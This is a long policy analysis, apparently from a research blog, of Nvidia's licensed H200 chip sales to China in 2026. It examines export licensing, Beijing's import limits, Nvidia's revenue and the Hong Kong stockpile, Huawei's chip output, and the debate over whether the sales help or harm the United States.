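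Huawei had already produced chips that rivaled the H20, so Chinese companies gave up less by refusing that chip than by refusing the H200. Reuters reported that the H200 was far more efficient than Huawei's Ascend 910C for the large-scale training of advanced models. Companies could also use the H200 with Nvidia's software. A company that switches to another maker's chips has to adapt its own software and may lose time finding and fixing faults.

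The Effective Altruism Forum post notes that China cannot buy Western chipmaking equipment, which limits the number of chips it can make as well as their quality. It adds that even the Ascend 910C probably came illicitly from a TSMC factory in Taiwan. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, told Feng that domestic chips were unlikely to fill China's computing gap soon and that this might be why Beijing would allow some H200s in.

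Other purchases point to the same shortage. In October 2026, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that US rules allow in China. At list price, the cards cost more than $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 each. These companies would have had little reason to order so many weaker American cards if they could get enough suitable Chinese ones.

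The companies seem to have had some influence. The Jerusalem Post attributes the August opening partly to pressure from ByteDance on the Chinese regulator. But by November, several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 chips each, when they had wanted hundreds of thousands.

### How well Lutnick's explanation holds up

Lutnick told the senators that Beijing had not let Chinese companies buy the H200, and that it wanted "to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry." His first claim was a fair description of the situation in April, but he overstated Beijing's refusal, because in January it had been willing to let at least four companies buy the chips on some terms.

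Later events support Lutnick's claim that Beijing was holding up the sales. By November, BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of the chips, Chinese companies wanted them, and they were just outside the mainland's customs border. They mainly lacked Beijing's approval for large-scale imports. This does not prove that the same was true in April, when Nvidia and its customers may still have had American conditions to satisfy, but the Chinese restrictions had been in place since January.

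Lutnick's account of the motive also fits most of the evidence, especially the reported quota for domestic chips and the reservation of inference for Chinese processors. The Hong Kong instruction fits less well. A Chinese company pays Nvidia the same amount for an H200 wherever it installs the chip, so sending the chips to Hong Kong does not keep that money in Chinese industry. If Beijing meant the instruction seriously, it was worried about Huawei's sales and also about relying on American hardware inside the mainland, which Lutnick did not mention.

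## Nvidia's orders, production and deliveries for China

Chinese companies were asking Nvidia for H200s before either government had settled its terms. Reuters reported that by December 2025 they had ordered more than two million for delivery in 2026, about three times the roughly 700,000 Nvidia had in stock. About 100,000 of the chips in stock were paired with one of Nvidia's own central processors. Reuters also reported that Nvidia had asked TSMC to make more, starting in the second quarter.

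Nvidia planned to charge about $27,000 per chip, depending on the size of the order. At that price the orders would have been worth about $54 billion:

2,000,000 × $27,000 = $54 billion

That is nearly as much as Nvidia's total revenue of $57.0 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025. But many of these orders were probably not firm.

The buyers had reason to find the price attractive. Reuters reported that a module of eight H200s would cost about 1.5 million yuan, compared with 1.2 million for eight H20s. The H200 module would cost 25 percent more but have over six times the computing speed. Unofficial sellers in China were charging more than 1.75 million yuan for it.

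Nvidia told customers in December that it hoped to deliver the first 40,000 to 80,000 chips from stock by mid-February, if Beijing agreed. It missed that date and did not announce its first US license until February 25.

### Who would lose if a government refused

Nvidia had lost $4.5 billion on the H20 in 2025, when the US government suddenly required a license for a chip the company had already built for China. Either the US or the Chinese government could cause a similar loss on the H200.

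In January 2026, Reuters reported that Nvidia was demanding full payment in advance from Chinese customers, although it had sometimes accepted a deposit in the past. Some customers could reportedly offer insurance or assets as security instead of cash. After ordering, customers reportedly could not cancel, get a refund or change the configuration. On these terms, a company ordering 75,000 chips, the number BIS later approved for several buyers, would have had to commit about $2 billion without knowing whether the chips would arrive.

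Nvidia denied the report within days, saying it would never require customers to pay for products they did not receive. The two accounts conflict on who would lose the money if Washington or Beijing blocked a delivery. No contract is public, so it is hard to know which is right. Nvidia may also have proposed strict terms and then dropped them when customers or reporters objected.

Later reporting suggests that Nvidia carried at least some of the risk. In August, The Jerusalem Post described the company as "stuck" with half a million chips, which would be odd if Chinese customers had paid for them and could not get their money back.

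### Production stops and starts

Huang said in early January that Nvidia had "fired up" its supply chain and that H200s were "flowing through the line," according to Fortune's *China Reportedly Tells Tech Firms to Pause Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026). At the same time, Beijing was reportedly telling tech firms to pause H200 orders.

Companies that make parts for the H200 stopped production about a week later, after Chinese customs blocked the chip, the Financial Times reported. They had been working around the clock to prepare for deliveries that could have begun in March. They risked losing money because parts designed for the H200 are hard to sell to anyone else.

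The Financial Times reported in early March that Nvidia had moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to its next-generation Rubin chips. On March 17, Huang announced that Nvidia was restarting H200 production. Nvidia and its suppliers had started, cut back and restarted production in about ten weeks.

These changes probably do not explain why Nvidia had delivered nothing by April 22. It had started the year with roughly 600,000 standalone H200s in stock, and its first licenses were for small amounts, so it could have supplied the first Chinese buyers from stock even if it had sold most of those chips elsewhere. A long pause in production would have mattered more if both governments had approved large deliveries, because an advanced chip takes months to make.

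### The first deliveries

Nvidia made its first licensed H200 shipments between late April and late July. AsiaOne treated Kessler's July 14 testimony as official confirmation that they had begun.

Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to July 26 came to less than about $890 million. At $27,000 per chip, that is fewer than 33,000 chips:

$890 million ÷ $27,000 ≈ 33,000

The deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent that the Financial Times reported in August are within this limit. The two companies would have paid around $540 million in total for about 10,000 chips each. Some of those chips may have arrived after July 26, in which case Nvidia would probably have counted them in the following quarter.

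Chief financial officer Colette Kress said in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the Hopper shipments were reducing the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct product costs. The 25 percent tariff, which Nvidia was absorbing, is an obvious reason. Kress left China data center sales out of the next quarter's forecast, citing "ongoing geopolitical uncertainty."

### What $2.4 billion bought

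Kress said on the November 17 earnings call that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the three months to October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was at least 2.7 times the previous quarter's total.

Licensed sales to China were still a small business for Nvidia, making up about 2.2 percent of that quarter's worldwide data center revenue, which Nvidia announced the same day as $107.6 billion. In August, Nvidia had predicted total revenue of $108.0 billion, plus or minus 2 percent, with no data center computing sales to China. It reported $115.8 billion. Without the $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China, revenue would have been $113.4 billion, more than $3 billion above the top of the forecast range.

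If the customs value matched the sale price, the tariff on these chips would have come to about $600 million.

Kress gave the sales in dollars, so the table estimates the number of chips at three prices. The lowest is a hypothetical discounted price for large orders, the middle one is the price Reuters reported in December, and the highest is roughly what a Chinese university paid per card in October.

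| Price per chip | Chips in $2.4 billion of sales |
| --- | --- |
| $20,000 | 120,000 |
| $27,000 | about 89,000 |
| $60,000 | 40,000 |

The middle estimate is the most useful because it uses a price that Nvidia reportedly planned to charge these same customers. But the true number would be lower than 89,000 chips if Nvidia raised the price between December and the autumn, when memory was becoming much more expensive, or if "Hopper data center products" included boards or whole systems, which cost more per chip than the chips alone.

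Adding the previous quarter's maximum of 33,000 gives up to about 122,000 chips in six months. Reported deliveries account for less than half of that. AsiaOne, citing a single person, reported that "several" large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each, which would total 50,000 if there were five.

As many as 72,000 chips would then be unaccounted for. Smaller buyers may have received some of them, and large companies may have taken delivery of others in Hong Kong. It is also possible that no chips are unaccounted for, if they cost much more than $27,000 each or if sales in the quarter to July were well below the maximum.

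### The chips in Hong Kong

The stockpile is much harder to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. The Jerusalem Post put it at about half a million chips in August, and two people told Reuters in early November that it was about 600,000, AsiaOne reported. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $16.2 billion:

600,000 × $27,000 = $16.2 billion

That is about five times the most Nvidia could have earned from licensed Hopper sales to China in the two quarters through October. If the $2.4 billion covered all 600,000 chips, Nvidia would have sold them for $4,000 each. So if the Reuters figure is even roughly right, most of the chips in Hong Kong were not part of the sales Kress reported.

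Nvidia may still have owned these H200s. It had $32 billion of inventory at the end of July, which could easily include half a million H200s valued at cost, although Kress attributed the increase in inventory to preparations for Rubin. Half a million is also close to the roughly 600,000 standalone H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock in December 2025. This could be a coincidence, since Nvidia had sold some chips and restarted production in the meantime.

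The tariff is a reason to doubt this explanation. The duty on 600,000 licensed chips at $27,000 each would be about $4 billion, or less if Nvidia declared a lower value. Nvidia would have paid this to move unsold chips to a place where few customers could use them.

Alternatively, server makers or distributors may have owned many of the chips. BIS had reportedly cleared Lenovo and Foxconn as buyers. Foxconn is Taiwanese, so Nvidia might not count a sale to it as a sale to China, even if a Chinese internet company was going to use the chips. In that case, Nvidia could have earned more from chips meant for China than the $2.4 billion suggests.

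A stockpile this large is also hard to reconcile with the licensing figures. BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 11, and at least 300,000 of them were AMD's. At most about 580,000 were therefore Nvidia's, fewer than the 600,000 reportedly in Hong Kong, even without counting any that had reached the mainland. Either BIS approved more after May 11, some of the chips came to Hong Kong without a license, or the 600,000 estimate is too high. The first is quite plausible, because the number of licensed buyers had grown by July.

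Kessler's July testimony helps date the stockpile. BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export licensing since 2020, so a chip sent there from the United States counts as exported to China. If exports to China were still minimal on July 14, any licensed chips in Hong Kong must mostly have arrived after that.

### When a chip in Hong Kong counts as sold

Under US accounting rules, Nvidia records revenue when control of the product passes to the customer. Signs that control has passed include the customer having legal title, having possession, and bearing the risk of loss or damage. If a customer pays in advance, Nvidia records the money as a liability, not revenue, until it hands over the chip.

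Beijing's approval therefore affects Nvidia's revenue only if the contract makes it a condition of the sale. If a company agreed to take delivery in Hong Kong, it could own the chips, and Nvidia could report the sale, while they were still in a warehouse without permission to enter the mainland. If the contract specified delivery in Beijing or Shenzhen, Nvidia might have to wait to report the sale.

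The table shows how the same licensed H200 can count as delivered by one measure and not by another.

| Where the chip is | Nvidia revenue | US export to China | Import into mainland China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In Taiwan, paid for in advance | No | No | No |
| In Hong Kong, still owned by Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
| In Hong Kong, owned by the customer | Yes | Yes | No |
| In the customer's mainland data center | Yes | Yes | Yes |

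The $2.4 billion could be entirely for chips that reached the mainland, or much of it could be for chips that customers owned in Hong Kong but could not bring into the mainland. Nvidia has not said how many chips were in each group.

### What the chips cost on the mainland

Buyers in mainland China were paying far more than Nvidia's planned price. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that by the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan there, about three times as much as a year earlier. AsiaOne reported that servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

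The H200 server price works out to at least 750,000 yuan per chip, while the eight-chip module that Nvidia meant to sell for 1.5 million yuan works out to less than 190,000. This fourfold difference overstates the markup on the chips, because the server price also covers processors, memory, storage and networking. The worldwide memory shortage must have raised the server price too.

Still, a threefold price increase in one year is hard to explain without a shortage of H200s on the mainland. If Beijing had let a large part of the Hong Kong stockpile across the border, the price would probably have fallen. Anyone who could get the chips in another way also stood to profit from the high price, and three people told Reuters that small quantities had come through intermediaries and indirect routes.

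### The halt in November

Kress announced the $2.4 billion and the end of the shipments on the same call. AsiaOne quoted her as saying, "We are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China." Nvidia had no current plans to resume the shipments.

Nvidia expected revenue of $130.0 billion in the quarter through January 2027, plus or minus 3 percent, and assumed no data center computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That assumption is weak evidence that Nvidia won't sell H200s to China in that quarter, because Nvidia made the same assumption in each of its previous three forecasts and then sold H200s to China in two of those quarters.

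| Quarter ended | China data center computing in the forecast | Licensed Hopper sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 26, 2026 | None | None |
| July 26, 2026 | None | Less than about $890 million |
| October 25, 2026 | None | $2.4 billion |
| January 2027 | None | Not yet known |

In November, Kress said for the first time that shipments had stopped. She did not say when Nvidia had made its last shipment, why it had stopped, or whether the halt was permanent.

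Beijing's refusal to allow large-scale imports would be enough reason for Nvidia not to send more chips to Hong Kong, since it had little to gain from doing so if hundreds of thousands were already waiting there. But this does not explain the timing very well unless the warehouses had only recently filled up, because Beijing had been restricting imports all year and Nvidia had shipped more chips in the latest quarter than ever before.

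Nvidia also had commercial reasons to stop making H200s for China. Kress had said in August that demand exceeded supply and that she expected this to last at least until the end of fiscal year 2028. Each H200 made for China used factory capacity and memory that could have gone into products with a higher margin and no tariff. This reason applies less to chips that Nvidia had already made, though it could presumably have sold those to other customers.

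Harvey Jones, whom Nvidia had just appointed as its first chair, said the board recognized that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace," Deccan Chronicle reported. He could have been referring to Washington, Beijing or both, and he did not present this as the reason for the halt.

Nvidia could stop without giving investors a detailed explanation because the 3 percent margin of error in its forecast was $3.9 billion, more than it had earned from licensed Hopper sales to China in the whole year.

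## The argument over whether selling the H200 helps or harms the United States

The argument over whether Washington should have allowed the shipments continued after Nvidia's halt. In early December 2026, Huang was still defending licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence in China's AI market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, said the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

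Both sides want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about how chip sales affect that lead. A year of evidence on Chinese chip supply has made parts of the disagreement easier to judge.

### The case for selling

Supporters expect China to build a large AI industry whether or not it can buy American chips, and they would rather it ran on Nvidia's chips and software than on Huawei's. Customers who switch chipmakers have to adapt their software, so sales today make later sales more likely. Sales to China also leave Huawei with fewer customers to pay for its next chip. When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the January rule, Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

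David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, put more weight on Huawei's revenue. In July 2025 he defended H20 sales by saying, "We are not selling the latest and greatest chips to China," according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). He argued that the sales would make it harder for Huawei to gain global market share. In December he made the same case for the H200, which he called a "lagging" chip. The administration justified approving H200 exports partly by saying the chip was 18 months behind Nvidia's newest ones, according to TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*.

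Huang argues that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. Nvidia said in December 2025 that three years of "overbroad export controls" had already "fueled America's foreign competitors." Another common argument is that revenue from China helps pay for research in the United States.

In the post announcing the sales, Trump (2025) gave mostly domestic reasons. He wrote that the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and complained that the Biden administration had made companies spend billions building "degraded" products that nobody wanted. But Chinese companies did want at least one of these products, the H20. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of it in a single quarter of 2025.

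The domestic benefits have been small so far. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the sales do little for American factories. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, estimated that the 25 percent charge would raise $6.5 billion, or 0.13 percent of US tax revenue, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. That would require $26 billion of sales, but Nvidia's licensed sales through October were less than $3.3 billion. In the better of the two quarters, they made up about 2 percent of its revenue, which cannot have made much difference to its research budget. Sales on the scale Huang had hoped for would matter more. He estimated the Chinese data center market at $50 billion for 2025, while Bloomberg Intelligence put the H200's potential at $10 billion a year.

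Some critics of the decision accept part of the reasoning behind it. Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote in *Warner’s Statement on Trump’s Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025) that the competition would come down to "whose ecosystem drives adoption and innovation globally." But he objected to what he called a "haphazard and transactional" export policy.

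### The case against selling

Opponents argue that China has the engineers, data and electricity it needs for AI, and that its main shortage is chips, which every H200 sold would help relieve. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, made this case to Lutnick in a December 12, 2025, letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), which he chairs. He called total available computing power "the single most decisive factor in advanced AI development" and wrote that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's supply. He also quoted SemiAnalysis: "China has no power constraints, just silicon constraints." Moolenaar presented his letter as a defense of the advantage that Trump's own export controls had secured.

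House members sent Lutnick another letter on January 12, the day before BIS issued its rule. In the letter (Office of Rep. Amo, 2026), they wrote that China could not make a chip as powerful as the H200 until 2028 and was therefore more than two years behind. They warned that the chips could serve military as well as civilian purposes. They also objected that the 25 percent charge gave the government a "perverse incentive" to approve more sales than national security would justify.

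Senators Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Andy Kim of New Jersey warned in a December 3 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025) that the H200 could strengthen Chinese surveillance, censorship and military systems. They added that American start-ups, universities and national laboratories were competing for the same limited supply. After Trump's announcement, Warren and six other Democrats asked in a December 12 letter, posted on the committee's website, how the decision would affect allies' willingness to maintain their own controls. They also complained of "the appearance of corruption and insider access," citing Huang's lobbying and a reported donation to Trump's ballroom. That complaint is about how the administration reached its decision and doesn't settle whether the sales would help or harm the United States.

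The January letter and the December 12 letter from the Senate Democrats both quote the Justice Department, which announced an H200 smuggling case hours before Trump approved H200 sales to China and called such chips "integral to modern military applications." The statement was awkward for the administration, but it is limited evidence of the chips' military value. Prosecutors announcing a case have reason to stress how serious the crime is, and the letters do not cite a technical assessment behind the statement.

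### How much computing power the sales would add

Whether the sales help or harm the United States depends mostly on the number of chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that the important difference was between selling a few hundred thousand H200-class chips and selling several million. Training the largest models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and a developer needs more for research and for serving customers.

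The two most detailed forecasts from December 2025 both assumed large sales. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. With unlimited H200 exports, it would gain 1.3 to 4.0 times as much if developers worked with 8-bit numbers, or 2.1 to 6.7 times as much if American companies made full use of Blackwell's 4-bit calculations. The institute's executive summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2 rather than 1.3.

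These ranges are wide because the institute ran nine scenarios with different levels of Chinese demand and chip supply. It assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much as they would have spent on Blackwells, that the Chinese government would add up to $15 billion in subsidies, and that smugglers would still bring in some Blackwells. It also wrote that China had imposed no restrictions on the H200, which stopped being true in January.

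Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that, assuming Nvidia exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could produce on its own in a year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each could build a data center nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus, then the largest in the world.

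These forecasts describe what unrestricted sales could have done, but actual sales can now be compared with an estimate of China's own production. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year, with the combined calculation speed of about 880,000 H100s. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so each H200 counts as one H100 in this comparison.

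| H200s supplied to China | Basis for the number | Compared with Huawei's estimated 2026 output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000,000 | McGuire's scenario for 2026 | 3.4 times |
| 1,000,000 | Institute for Progress's upper estimate of what the January rule permits | 1.1 times |
| 600,000 | Chips reported in Hong Kong in November 2026 | 0.7 times |
| Up to 122,000 | Licensed sales through October, at $27,000 per chip | 0.14 times |

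The licensed sales equaled about a seventh of Huawei's output. They were useful to the companies that got the chips but fell far short of the change opponents feared. Letting in the Hong Kong stockpile would have a much larger effect.

The second row of the table looks inconsistent with the source of its first number. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) put one million H200s at about four times what China could manufacture that year, not 1.1 times. The difference may come from foreign parts. Epoch AI counts Huawei chips made with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. It estimates that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's, or about 230,000 H100s in 2026:

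1,000,000 ÷ 230,000 ≈ 4.3

Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. They had access to the equivalent of about one million H100s this way in 2026 and were on course for 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post. That is at least eight times what the licensed H200s supplied. In November, however, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "the remote access has been curtailed," according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). If Chinese companies lose much of their rented capacity, each H200 they can own becomes more valuable to them.

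Sacks's description of the H200 as "lagging" is accurate for a single chip, but developers connect thousands of chips and can make up for weaker ones by buying more of them. The Institute for Progress estimated that a cluster of H200s could match a Blackwell cluster for 8-bit training for about 50 percent more money. With 4-bit numbers, however, H200s give only about 20 percent as much performance per dollar as Blackwell chips. The H200 would therefore lose value quickly if developers learned to train large models in 4 bits.

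### What the sales cost American buyers

Warren's concern about American start-ups and laboratories depends on whether the chips come from existing stock or new production. The Institute for Progress found only weak public evidence that selling existing stock would take chips from Americans. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwell. But the price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour to about $4.00 during 2025, so some American customers might have bought the chips at the price offered to China. The question can't be settled without Nvidia's order records, which are private.

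For new chips the institute found strong evidence of a cost. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a B200 uses eight stacks of the same type. If memory makers cannot produce more, the memory in 100,000 H200s could have gone into 75,000 B200s:

100,000 × 6/8 = 75,000

Each B200 has about 2.3 times the H200's total processing performance, so the United States gives up more computing power than China gains:

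0.75 × 2.3 ≈ 1.7

By this method, the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia had reportedly made for China by early March used enough memory for about 188,000 B200s. The estimate assumes that memory supply was fixed, which is close to what manufacturers reported for 2026. Nvidia could have covered all its licensed sales through October from the 700,000 H200s it had in stock in December 2025. Those sales therefore need not have hurt American buyers much, but Nvidia's preparations for larger sales probably did.

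### How good and how plentiful Huawei's chips are

The administration approved the H200 partly because it judged that Huawei already had systems of comparable power, TTNews reported. Officials mainly cited the CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and compared it with Nvidia's NVL72, which has 72 Blackwell chips. They also reportedly expected Huawei's 910C production capacity to rise to "a few million" in 2026.

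Moolenaar accepted that the CloudMatrix outperformed the NVL72, but pointed out that it needed more than five times as many chips. This is a serious drawback for a country short of chips. McGuire estimated that even with very high production, Huawei could make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia made almost 300,000 comparable ones.

The 2026 evidence supports the opponents on how much Huawei can produce. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. In the full report behind that summary, Epoch AI estimated that only 430,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips would be 910Cs, a small fraction of what the White House reportedly expected. Half would be the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory because Huawei cannot get enough of the fast kind. Even at the upper end of Epoch AI's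 margin of error, Huawei would reach only 6 percent of Nvidia's output.

The opponents had also underestimated Huawei. McGuire called an assumption of 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 "very aggressive", as it was double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now believes that Huawei made about that many. McGuire's conclusion still holds, because he calculated that even 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power.

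In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI used satellite images to count the cooling units at Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. They used the count to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and so how much power the servers could use. They then inferred from Huawei's sales which chips filled the racks. They concluded that the working buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

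This is about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is only about 12 percent of Colossus 2's computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 104,000 for late December 2026, when another building should start operating, and 141,000 for early 2028, when one more should follow.

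Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Even modest H200 sales are significant by that standard. The 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong would have more than seven times Horinger's computing power, and the licensed chips sold through October could have exceeded it on their own.

One report points the other way. The Chinese AI developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data center with only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it, according to James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. Horinger has about 170 megawatts of power for its servers. At the same efficiency, a full gigawatt would support the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s:

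81,000 × 1,000/170 ≈ 480,000

That would be more than half of Huawei's output for 2026, so it seems likely that much of the site is still empty. Satellite images could show whether it is. If the site is full, the estimates of Chinese supply are too low.

China has plenty of data center space for more chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counted more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity there, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States, though these totals are not limited to AI. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had postponed selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded its supply.

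The supporters have a better case on quality. On December 1, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and said the chips were already handling substantial customer traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token, a word or part of a word, and then received about 138 tokens per second. The requests were long, averaging about 98,000 tokens.

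The short wait is less impressive than it looks because the chips had to process less than 3 percent of the average request's input from scratch. DeepSeek had stored its processing of the other 97.2 percent from earlier requests, according to *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Still, a leading Chinese company is serving its customers on Huawei hardware at a good speed, which fits Beijing's policy of leaving inference to Chinese chips.

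DeepSeek's figures are for inference and do not show that the Ascend 950 is good enough for training. Its best version has about half the H100's 8-bit calculation speed, by Epoch AI's figures, although its memory bandwidth is comparable. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's, while Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. They also write that DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs, so they do not think better software has ended the shortage.

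The best evidence that Huawei's chips are good would be a leading model trained entirely on them. The Chinese delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. If several companies did the same at a reasonable cost, the H200 would be worth much less to China, and withholding it would achieve less.

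### Whether refusing sales speeds up Chinese chipmaking

Four days after Trump announced the sales, Sacks said the sales might not work as planned. "They're rejecting our chips," he told Bloomberg, citing an unnamed news article. He thought China wanted "semiconductor independence." He said the administration had hoped to take market share from Huawei, but "the Chinese government has figured that out."

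Beijing conditionally approved more than 400,000 H200s the month after Sacks said it was rejecting them. But he was largely right about the motive, which weakens his own case for selling. Nvidia can take customers from Huawei only if those customers are free to choose. Because inference is largely reserved for Chinese chips, H200 sales would displace few Huawei chips and mostly add to China's total supply, as the Institute for Progress had predicted.

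Beijing's behavior also counts against McGuire's argument. He wrote in December that its refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. If so, China should have accepted the H200 in large numbers once Washington offered it, but by November 2026 it still had not. Beijing could have been holding out for Blackwell, but a real preference for Chinese chips is a simpler explanation.

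The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate in China in which one camp argued that the country should buy the most advanced chips it could get, because its AI development would otherwise fall well behind America's. The import limits look like a compromise between this camp and those who put self-reliance first.

Huang's warning about a protected market is therefore hard to apply to 2026, when Beijing was protecting Huawei whatever Washington did. Refusing to sell the H200 would probably not have helped Huawei much that year. Huawei could already sell every chip it made, and memory supply limited how many it could make, so extra customers would not have increased its output. American controls on memory and chipmaking equipment affected Huawei's production far more directly than the H200 policy did.

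The argument is stronger over a longer period. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) measured how often software developers copied public language-model projects to work on them around the time of major US policy changes. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The gap was widest around export controls on computing power. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted toward methods that need less computing power.

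These results show an association, and Chinese developers may have become more active at those times for other reasons. The study also measures work on AI models, not chip production. Jin and colleagues note that Chinese five-year plans already prioritized self-reliance in technology before the United States restricted AI chips in 2022. The controls probably gave Chinese companies another reason to pursue that goal.

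The software DeepSeek published in December shows how such a change can last. Other companies can now use it to run models on Huawei chips, and they would still have it if the United States later decided to sell more H200s. However, the software also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so it makes it easier for DeepSeek and other companies both to leave Nvidia and to return.

Evidence that Huawei had unsold chips, or that Chinese chipmakers cut their investment plans when H200s arrived, would strengthen the case for selling. So far there is more evidence of the opposite. The week Trump approved H200 sales to China, Bloomberg reported that China was considering up to $70 billion in incentives for its chip industry. This could change as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028. American chips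 might then compete with Huawei's for the same customers, although the H200 would be too old by then to be the chip being sold.

### Whether anyone can prevent military use

Opponents argue that H200s could help the Chinese military even if it did not buy them itself. Warren and Kim cited a Reuters report in which a US official said that DeepSeek was aiding China's military. They also quoted prosecutors in a November 2025 smuggling case, who said China wanted such chips for "military modernization efforts," for designing and testing weapons of mass destruction, and for surveillance. After Trump's announcement, Warren and her colleagues asked Lutnick whether he would approve a license for DeepSeek.

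The letters support the claim that the military is interested in AI chips, but they could not show that it had misused licensed H200s, because the senators wrote them months before any were delivered.

The January rule forbids military use, but this is harder to enforce when the chips are used remotely. Moving the chips is the easiest misuse to detect, since an inspector could visit a data center and count them. BIS would need Chinese cooperation for such a visit, and *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* notes that the bureau lacks both resources and legal jurisdiction in China. If a military research institute rented computing power through a company with a harmless name, only the cloud provider would be able to notice.

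Controlling what the chips produce is harder still. A company could train a model on H200s for civilian customers and then give the military a copy, without moving a chip or letting anyone log in. If the company publishes the model, the military can download it.

Nvidia also has to vouch for its customers, and members of both parties doubt that it is equipped to do so. In early December 2026, leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Huang and Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said afterward that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance, according to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). Meeks said Huang had named Teter as the person responsible, but Teter had said it was not really him. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, compared Nvidia's controls to those of a video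 game chip company. These are the lawmakers' descriptions of closed interviews.

The administration says the existing limits are enough. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," Bessent said in November. Regular inspections and devices that report a chip's location would make that claim more convincing for chips that someone might move, but they would do little about rented computing power and nothing about copied models.

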